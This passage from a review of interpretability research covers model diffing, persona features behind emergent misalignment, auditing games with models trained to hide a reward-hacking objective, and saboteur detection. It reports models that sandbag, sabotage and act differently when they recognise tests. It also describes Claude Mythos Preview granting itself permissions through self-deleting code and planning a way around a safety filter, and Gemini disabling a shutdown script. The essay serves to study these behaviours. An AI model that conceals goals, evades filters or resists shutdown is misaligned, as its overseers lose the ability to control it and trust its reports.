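over many texts, and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. They also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, which tells the two errors apart. When they compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, 3,176 features seemed to belong to the chat model alone, but most of them failed this check.

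They dropped the penalty and instead allowed only a fixed number of active features, averaging 100 per token. Splitting a concept in two then uses two of the allowed features instead of one, and nothing pushes a weak direction to zero. Most of the features that now looked specific to the chat model passed the check. Many also had clear descriptions, such as a user stating something false or asking about the model's own feelings.

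In a causal test, the team added these features to the base model's activations and fed the result into the later layers of the chat model. Near the start of an answer, adding the half of the features that looked most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%.

The repaired crosscoder still cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now activates in different situations, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning built a new mechanism or redirected an existing one.

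### Traces of narrow and ordinary training

A much simpler comparison can also reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. In 2025 researchers subtracted a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version on the first few tokens of random text. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it wrote, the text resembled the fine-tuning data in format and subject. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only question the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and included some with emergent misalignment.

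These models were all trained on narrow data. If every training example concerns the same subject, a constant push towards that subject helps with all of them, so training does little to confine the push to relevant text. Ordinary post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, covers many subjects, so it does not necessarily produce such a push.

Minder and colleagues' results suggest that chat training does leave traces, though of another kind. About 40% of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at these markers alone reproduced its predictions about as well as adding the better half of the features. Over whole answers, however, what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did.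 A researcher could therefore identify some effects of ordinary training but would miss a large part of them. The team studied only a single layer of small models. Success on narrowly trained models is also likely to overstate how well model diffing would work on a commercial assistant.

### Steering directions and mechanisms

Strengthening or weakening the persona features changes the model's misconduct, so they do more than correlate with it. A mechanistic explanation would also have to show which parts of a prompt activate these features and how later layers turn them into a particular answer. The OpenAI study does not trace these steps and suggests that doing so may require work on circuits.

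Experiments on open models support the idea that a change in very few directions is enough. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in 2025 in models with as few as 500 million parameters, and with LoRA corrections of rank 1 to a single matrix. The matrices *A* and *B* are then a single row *a* and a single column *b*, so the corrected matrix gives

*W′x = Wx + s (a · x) b*

Training can only add *a · x* times one fixed direction, *b*. Another group, working independently of OpenAI, found features that had become stronger in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen.

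Nadaf tested the persona account more strictly on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by fixing the directions before any fine-tuning. He ran the same answers through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects. These sets overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

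| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

Adding a random direction to the model before fine-tuning caused no misalignment. When the persona directions were removed only after fine-tuning, misconduct fell by about a third, so the fine-tuned model's misconduct may also have depended on other mechanisms.

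The 0.0% result is hard to interpret because the model also failed to learn the harmful advice it was being trained on. The intervention may have made it unable to give bad advice of any kind, in which case there was no narrow misbehavior to generalize. Nadaf also did not reproduce the contrast between insecure code and its educational version that defined emergent misalignment. In his models, training on insecure code caused misalignment in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers, and training on the educational version did so in 4.5% to 8.0%. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers a single model.

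Other operations on similar directions have had different effects. Nadaf reports that, in a 7-billion-parameter model, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that pushing activations away from the persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Someone who knew only that the direction controls misconduct would have expected misalignment to fall. The paper's explanation is that the model learned to compensate for the push during training.

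Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the persona out of the weights, and none removed it. After one of these edits, adding the persona directions at the same strength as before still brought the misconduct back, and about 97% of the persona lay within the space the edit was meant to clear. Developers can use the directions to steer a model, but they cannot yet use them to identify which weights produce the persona or to work out how to remove it.

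## Auditing a model for a hidden objective

The OpenAI team that found the persona features already knew how its models misbehaved. An auditor examining a new model has to find out whether anything is wrong, and the model may have learned to hide the problem. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an "auditing game" that tested this harder task. One group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who did not know the objective tried to discover it.

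### A model that conceals its motive

The model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model is a second network that scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, in place of human judges. Real reward models have flaws, such as scoring flattery too highly, which a language model can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues made up 52 more flaws, or biases, and trained the model to exploit them.

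Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and described its three stages:

1. The model trains on invented documents about the biases. According to these documents, reward models prefer answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or write numbers with needless decimal places.
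2. Further training rewards the model for acting on the biases. The researchers leave five biases out of this stage, so the model only ever reads about them.
3. The researchers try to make the model confess, and train it to give answers that reveal nothing.

The replicated model also began to exploit the five biases left out of the second stage, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. The objective also included concealment, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training. Before the third stage, when a user asked why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds, the model cited the biases. After that stage, it said only that it found the format helpful.

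### What the four teams had to work with

Anyone chatting with the model could notice odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. To win, a team had to find the single motive behind dozens of these habits. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively.

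Because the winners had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show what they could have done with the weights alone. The internal tools also depended on the data, since Marks's team had trained their sparse autoencoder on the invented documents, which an outside auditor might never see. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that interpretability tools had helped auditors win this game by leading them from the strange behaviour to the training data that caused it.

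In the replication, for example, one autoencoder feature was active both when the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding a decimal place, and on the documents that described the biases. An auditor who searched the training data for text that activates this feature would probably find the explanation. This autoencoder had not been trained on the documents, so the advantage Marks's team had is not always necessary. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew the objective when they picked out the feature, and were unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know the objective. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the objective.

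Unusual prompts could also reveal the objective. The model had learned to conceal it when answering as an assistant, so Marks's team made it write the user's next message instead, and 1.2% of these samples contained information about the biases. When the model continued a text describing the assistant in the third person, 11.4% of samples did. Both methods failed on the replicated model after its third stage of training, so their success depends on how thoroughly the model has been trained to conceal its objective.

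The game was also limited to one model with one objective that researchers had planted, and the teams knew there was something to find. It included no model without a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms. A real hidden objective might also arise without any documents that describe it.

### Automated auditors

A human team can play the auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning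 were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may succeed less often on other models.

In May 2026 Anthropic took the training data away and tested a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then reconstructs it, but the compressed form is ordinary text:

*activation → written description → reconstructed activation*

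One copy of the language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered activation closely matches the original. Auditors with this tool found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors who had only other interpretability tools.

This is better evidence for internal tools than the original game provided, because the auditors could not search the data. Even so, the best auditors missed the motive at least 85% of the time. The tool's descriptions can also be false. In one case it reported a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Training rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the activation, and one with the right theme but invented details may do that quite well. Anthropic advises looking for recurring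 themes and checking them by other methods.

### Fifty-six models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) addressed the reliance on a single model by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess it, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

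The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each attempt with ten guesses, any of which could count as a success. Some of the results are:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
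| Choosing the start of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools prompt the model without examining its internals. Each uses a second language model to write varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three methods, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. The comparison therefore partly measures how convenient each tool was for this agent.

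The five internal tools included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Their usefulness depended on how the target was trained. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering lowered this average because it made models admit to faults they did not have. The other four tools averaged about 51%. Text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6% on the same models. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the internal tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, the auditor did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with them than with chat alone.

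Internal evidence did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 attempts through chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards regulation, but it succeeded in 15 with text completion. Another model had learned to submit fake solutions to impossible programming problems. The autoencoder found features for the format of these problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

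Sheshadri and colleagues warn that these models may be easier to audit than real ones because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces, as earlier experiments on model diffing found. They also cite another case where questioning failed, a 2025 game in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own release procedure using behavioural evidence. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two models without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A researcher who normally does such audits then classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one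 saboteur, because averaging obscured evidence from single conversations. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what it was doing, so the test was much easier than the 2025 game in that respect.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviour that arose by itself. They collected thousands of unexpected behaviours, edited their prompts, and measured whether each edit changed how often the behaviour occurred. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding mistake that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

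An AI agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also examine the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

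The tools often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could usually see both in the conversation. The tools almost never described the causal connection between them, which was what the agent needed. They might still be more useful on sophisticated deception, since the behaviours tested were mostly simple and anyone could find the true answer by running the edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive for now.

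### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), which reports how the company tested the model, has a section on the model's internals, including comparisons between stages of training. The main concern was that a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

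Anthropic found that features related to evaluations became more active during post-training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that the researchers then steered the model away from these features, and from directions obtained by contrasting statements that a scenario was real with statements that it was fictional. The model mentioned being tested less often and in some cases misbehaved more, which is causal evidence that recognizing tests affected its behavior. But Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* adds that, even with this recognition suppressed, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. The experiment gave Anthropic some reason to trust the good results that it could not have gotten from questioning the model alone.

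Anthropic left out the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model kept writing that it was being tested, according to an extract from the system card published by the programmer Simon Willison. The researchers assumed that the model also recognised tests when it did not mention them. Descriptions produced by natural language autoencoders later gave some support to that kind of assumption. On a test of destructive behaviour in coding, they suggested that a Claude model recognised the test 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure for real conversations was below 1%.

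The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026, contains a longer investigation of destructive actions by earlier versions of the model. Anthropic took records of real coding sessions, cut them off just before the model did something destructive, and steered the model as it continued from there. Steering toward calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering toward frustration or careful thinking had the opposite effect.

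Steering also showed that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled as representing unsafe and risky code was active during the attempt. Weakening the feature made the model continue by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often refused to continue. Anthropic suggested that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it.

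Other claims in the card rest on readings of the model's activations, without a comparable experiment. In one session, an earlier version of Mythos Preview gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that deleted itself after running. The model wrote a comment in the code with an innocent reason. But features for manipulation and concealment were active, and a tool that translates activations into words described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic had not seen such cover-ups in the final version.

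In another session, a safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, yet the written descriptions presented the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model represented that it was bypassing a check, but not that doing so was wrong. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, object to this type of inference. Anthropic's conclusion is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it represented the plan as wrong, and testing that requires changing the prompt or the activations.

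The evidence in these analyses consists of features, steering directions and written descriptions, and none of them traced a circuit from the prompt to the action. As with the persona features, steering shows an effect on behaviour but not the steps that produce it. Probes reveal even less about those steps. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a 2024 study in which simple probes detected when models with a planted trigger were about to misbehave, which may be enough for an alarm but does not explain the behaviour.

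Determining what post-training had changed was also difficult in the Mythos investigation. Steering with a given feature often had different effects before and after training, so a rise in the feature's activation did not explain the change in behaviour. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands sometimes worked better. In the clearest practical success, natural language autoencoders helped researchers find the training examples that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

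Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes the decision to the model's ability to find unknown security flaws in almost all widely used software. The internal evidence of misconduct does not seem to have been the reason.

### The 2027 aim and the survey's answer

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He envisioned something like a medical scan that would be likely to reveal deception, a desire for power and many other faults, and he expected such scans to become a key part of how developers test and release the most capable models. But he would "bet strongly" only on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and he feared that very powerful AI might arrive first.

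Results up to late 2026 fall well short of reliable detection. Auditors who had the newest tool but not the training data missed a planted motive in most attempts. Across the 56 models, internal tools helped auditors find some kinds of target and hindered them with others. Better agents may raise detection rates, and the deadline has not passed. But nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems, so it's hard to say what would count as detecting most of them.

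In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they don't give a general yes. They argue that tests of behaviour and standard safety training are not robust against a model that deceives its developers, which is a reason to look inside the model. But they also write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures. They treat interpretability as one of several methods, to be used alongside tests of behaviour.

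They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. For example, a developer who saw that strengthening Mythos Preview's feature for unsafe code made the model refuse might use the feature as a safeguard. But in some other settings, strengthening such features moderately made misconduct more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. A safeguard tested in one setting could therefore make the model more dangerous in another.

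## Google DeepMind's change of course and the dispute over aims

Mixed results like those from auditing have divided researchers over what mechanistic interpretability should try to achieve. Some still hope to reverse-engineer whole networks, while others will accept any use of a model's internals that helps with a safety problem. Even before this split, people used the term "mechanistic interpretability" to mean different things.

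### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in the article series that began with *Zoom In*. At the time, most interpretability research on image models used saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. A saliency map may mark a dog's snout as important without showing what the network does with it. Doubts about these maps were growing, and Olah wanted a name that set the study of circuits apart from them.

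The term has since acquired four meanings:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the community that formed around the name.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

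A probe that reads a word's part of speech from a model's activations, without intervening on them, fits the broad technical meaning but not the narrow one. Some researchers want an even stricter definition, requiring an explanation of the complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude the original account of induction heads, which explains only part of the path. Jacob Andreas, who studies language models, wrote in 2024 that the main difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be the authors' social network.

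### Two communities

By 2016, researchers in natural language processing were examining what networks had learned about grammar. They started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and their field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020. They trained probes, studied attention patterns and linked concepts to individual neurons, sometimes checking the results with causal interventions. They also learned to distrust easy successes, because some probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from those of a trained network.

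Olah's circuits were new to image research. But when he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, others had already pursued similar goals there for years. Many of the people who followed them came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. They often believed that AI might threaten human existence and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed academic publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed.

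When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, the older community complained that they ignored earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to address about five years of research on its topic. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to a paper from that year on ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model, although two groups had used the technique in 2020. The guide also counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but excluded ROME, which relies on it.

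Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from natural language processing, so their history mostly gives that field's side of the dispute, but they credit the newcomers with original findings. For example, earlier studies had described single attention heads that behaved predictably, whereas the work on induction heads explained how two heads work together.

The older community then adopted the label, partly for practical reasons. Students were asking to work on mechanistic interpretability, and charities in the effective altruism movement had given millions of dollars in grants for it. The label also let established researchers join the conversation behind much of the field's growth. But Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that many newcomers cared about interpretability mainly as a way to make AI safe. If safety researchers stopped believing it could do that, the field could lose some of its people and funding.

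### Probes for harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported results that had made them less confident in sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so they couldn't check an autoencoder's dictionary directly. Instead they chose the practical task of detecting whether a user's request was harmful, even if the user had disguised it with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals.

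The team compared two kinds of probe on activations from one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe calculates

*score = w · x + b*

where *x* is the vector of activations. Training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the probe can use every entry of *x*. A sparse probe first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder and then uses only *k* of its features:

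*score = Σ cᵢ fᵢ(x) + b*

Here *fᵢ(x)* is the strength of feature *i* and *cᵢ* is its learned weight. The sum runs over a few features that separate harmful from harmless prompts in the training data. If *k* is 1, the probe is a single feature.

The researchers expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe is flexible enough to fit incidental patterns in the training data, such as punctuation, whereas features for danger or violence should still be relevant when the wording changes.

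The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 similar ones and 3,850 from other sources. The training prompts included four jailbreaks, and the prompts from other sources used two different ones. Both sets also included some harmless requests about alarming text, which a probe that merely reacted to alarming words would get wrong. These included requests to count the text's words in the training prompts and to repeat it in capitals in the prompts from other sources.

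The score was the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single features could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the sparse probe was almost perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

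The autoencoder itself had lost some of the information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the real activations, but only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the linear probe also benefited from data they had helped to clean. One of the autoencoder features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed clues of this kind before the comparison. Harmful intent may also be a poor test of a dictionary. If it depends on many concepts at once, or on the labellers' opinions, even a perfect dictionary would have no short description of it.

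One task would not have justified a change of direction, and the team also relied on other negative results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse probes on a wide range of datasets and found that the probes rarely beat simpler methods. The researchers could also find faults in datasets without autoencoders. Their study is not fully independent of the team's own, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

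A different kind of test later supported the team's doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

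Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They kept the tool and still expected it to help with unexplained behaviour and faulty datasets. Linear probes, which outperformed sparse autoencoders, had been standard in the older community for years.

### The case for pragmatic interpretability

The team's doubts soon extended to the field's original goal. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in July 2025, Nanda had come to think that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. He now saw a high chance of a moderate benefit rather than a low chance of an enormous one. As Wiblin put it to him, someone who understood 90% of a model could still miss deception in the other 10%. Nanda recommended combining several imperfect safeguards.

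Later that year Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the alternative, which Nanda also presented in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). It recommends that researchers pick a safety goal and then find a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. For example, the auditing game can be the proxy task for finding hidden motives in future models. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals.

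The team's main example was Anthropic's experiment on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it rose to roughly 8% when researchers steered the model away from recognising tests. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. The researchers could tell that the 0% rate was misleading even though they understood little of how the model recognised tests.

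Another example needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and was warned that it would be shut down when it requested the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning, in which it seemed unsure whether finishing the problems mattered more than allowing the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. A model's written reasoning can be misleading, but changing the prompt tested the explanation directly.

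The best argument for this approach is that researchers can find mistakes through a practical task that they would miss using their field's own measures. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs with lower reconstruction error. But no one knew how low the error had to be for the features to be useful, so the team could infer little from the improvement about whether the method would work. The test on harmful intent provided clearer evidence, though only for that task.

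Under the new policy, the team holds projects on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because results there may not carry over to the most capable models. The addition algorithm and the indirect-object circuit come from such models. The team concluded that its new programme was no longer mechanistic interpretability, but considered the question unimportant.

A proxy can also mislead. The team itself gives the example of a lie detector that could get a perfect score by catching only open admissions, while missing strategic deception. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), a forum post, argues that if interpretability research has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the projects that survive will be those that do well on the task, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

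The best example Google DeepMind's team gives doesn't fully follow the team's advice either. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic began the Sonnet experiment by wondering what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey regards measurable tasks as a useful final check but is wary of letting them guide the research. The team accepts that this approach has worked unusually well for his group, which has early access to new models and good judgement about what to explore.

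### The case for the ambitious aim

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong.

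His more important argument is that future AI will probably differ greatly from today's, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who knows why a method works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

The later history of ROME illustrates the danger, although Nanda described it to Wiblin to show that several explanations can fit the same result. Researchers used the method to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to change what the model knew, because the model also gave directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. But if a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". The edit had apparently added a very strong association with Rome without removing the old one with Paris. The edit passed the obvious tests but failed on a question that nobody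 would have thought to ask without some idea of how the edit worked.

A reader who commented on Gao's essay added that if developers train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may be honest, or it may deceive in a form the probe can't detect. A fuller understanding of the model could let them correct the cause of the deception instead of just suppressing the probe's signal.

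Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks a way to measure progress. He proposes two kinds of test:

- **Feature quality:** researchers write an explanation of a feature, predict its activations from the explanation, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. The model should perform as well as before.
- **Circuit faithfulness:** researchers show that a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, using stricter interventions than most papers do.

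Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to start with weaker ones. Gao sees this as room for measurable progress, but it also shows that existing methods are far from the goal.

As evidence of progress, he compares the indirect-object circuit with those in weight-sparse transformers. The older circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The test of the sparse circuits was also slightly stricter, because the team replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over general text instead of text from the same task. But the older circuit came from GPT-2 small, an ordinary model. Gao believes researchers could extend the method to such models, though this remains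 to be shown. He also says that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

Another commenter doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question about it with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Backup heads and negative heads, like those in the indirect-object circuit, make that difficult in practice. The commenter saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to get a more reliable answer than simpler methods give.

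Google DeepMind's team "can't rule out" that ambitious goals would work with more time, and Gao concedes that they may be impossible. In the meantime, the team wants to judge ambitious projects by their results on practical tasks, while Gao wants explanations to pass harder tests of accuracy. The two sides also have different time horizons. The team wants research to be useful within about ten years and gives substantial weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive within two to five.

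The pragmatic side has better evidence so far, since simple methods have already changed how a company interpreted a safety test. Gao's case depends on how valuable full understanding would be, which doesn't make achieving it more likely. But Gao identifies a weakness in the pragmatic approach that good results on today's models cannot remove, because nobody can yet test a safety method on the future models it is meant for.

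### Six research orientations

By November 2026 the division had become more than a choice between two camps. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe six orientations, or research programmes with different goals and assumptions, and rate them:

| Orientation | Aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Help with safety problems without full understanding | Short | High | Medium |
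| Ambitious | Explain a model's computation completely | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities and mechanisms form in training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and control behaviour by studying training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Use AI to find and describe mechanisms at scale | Short | Medium | Low |

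Developmental research and interpretability across time both follow a model through training. Developmental research aims to explain mathematically how mechanisms form, while interpretability across time aims to prevent unwanted behaviour before it appears. In one study with the latter aim, O'Brien and colleagues removed material on biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models remained resistant to learning the subject even after 10,000 updates on 300 million tokens of text about it.

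Introspective methods are easy to use because anyone can ask a model a question. But the answer may be plausible and still unrelated to what the model did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic described carrying the 1, which it had not done. The survey therefore recommends treating such answers as hypotheses to test by other means, and never as proof that a model has no hidden goal. Automated methods can cover far more of a model than people can, but an error in the system that writes the descriptions may affect every description. The survey suggests that experts check a random sample, for instance 5%.

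The ratings are Barez and colleagues' judgements, not measurements. Ambitious research is rated "high" for what complete understanding would offer, but its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. The categories also overlap, since researchers who build weight-sparse transformers make a practical change to a model's design to pursue the ambitious goal. Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach for immediate safety measures and the ambitious one for anyone who wants a long-term guarantee that a model won't cause harm. They leave open how to divide money and researchers among the six categories.

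### How the neuron studies fit the dispute

In October 2026, Cammarata claimed that networks are "already clean". If the claim held up, it would help the ambitious side, because superposition was one of the obstacles that led Google DeepMind's team to change course. Nanda, the best-known advocate of the pragmatic approach, was unconvinced. He worried about what even correct descriptions might miss, a concern close to his reason for giving up on full reverse engineering.

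The response on the ambitious side is harder to characterise. The neuron counts in the LessWrong study matter most to anyone seeking a complete explanation, because it would have to cover more neurons in a larger model. Goodfire's test of its written descriptions resembled Gao's test of feature quality, but the descriptions restored only part of the lost performance, and Gao's test would require no loss.
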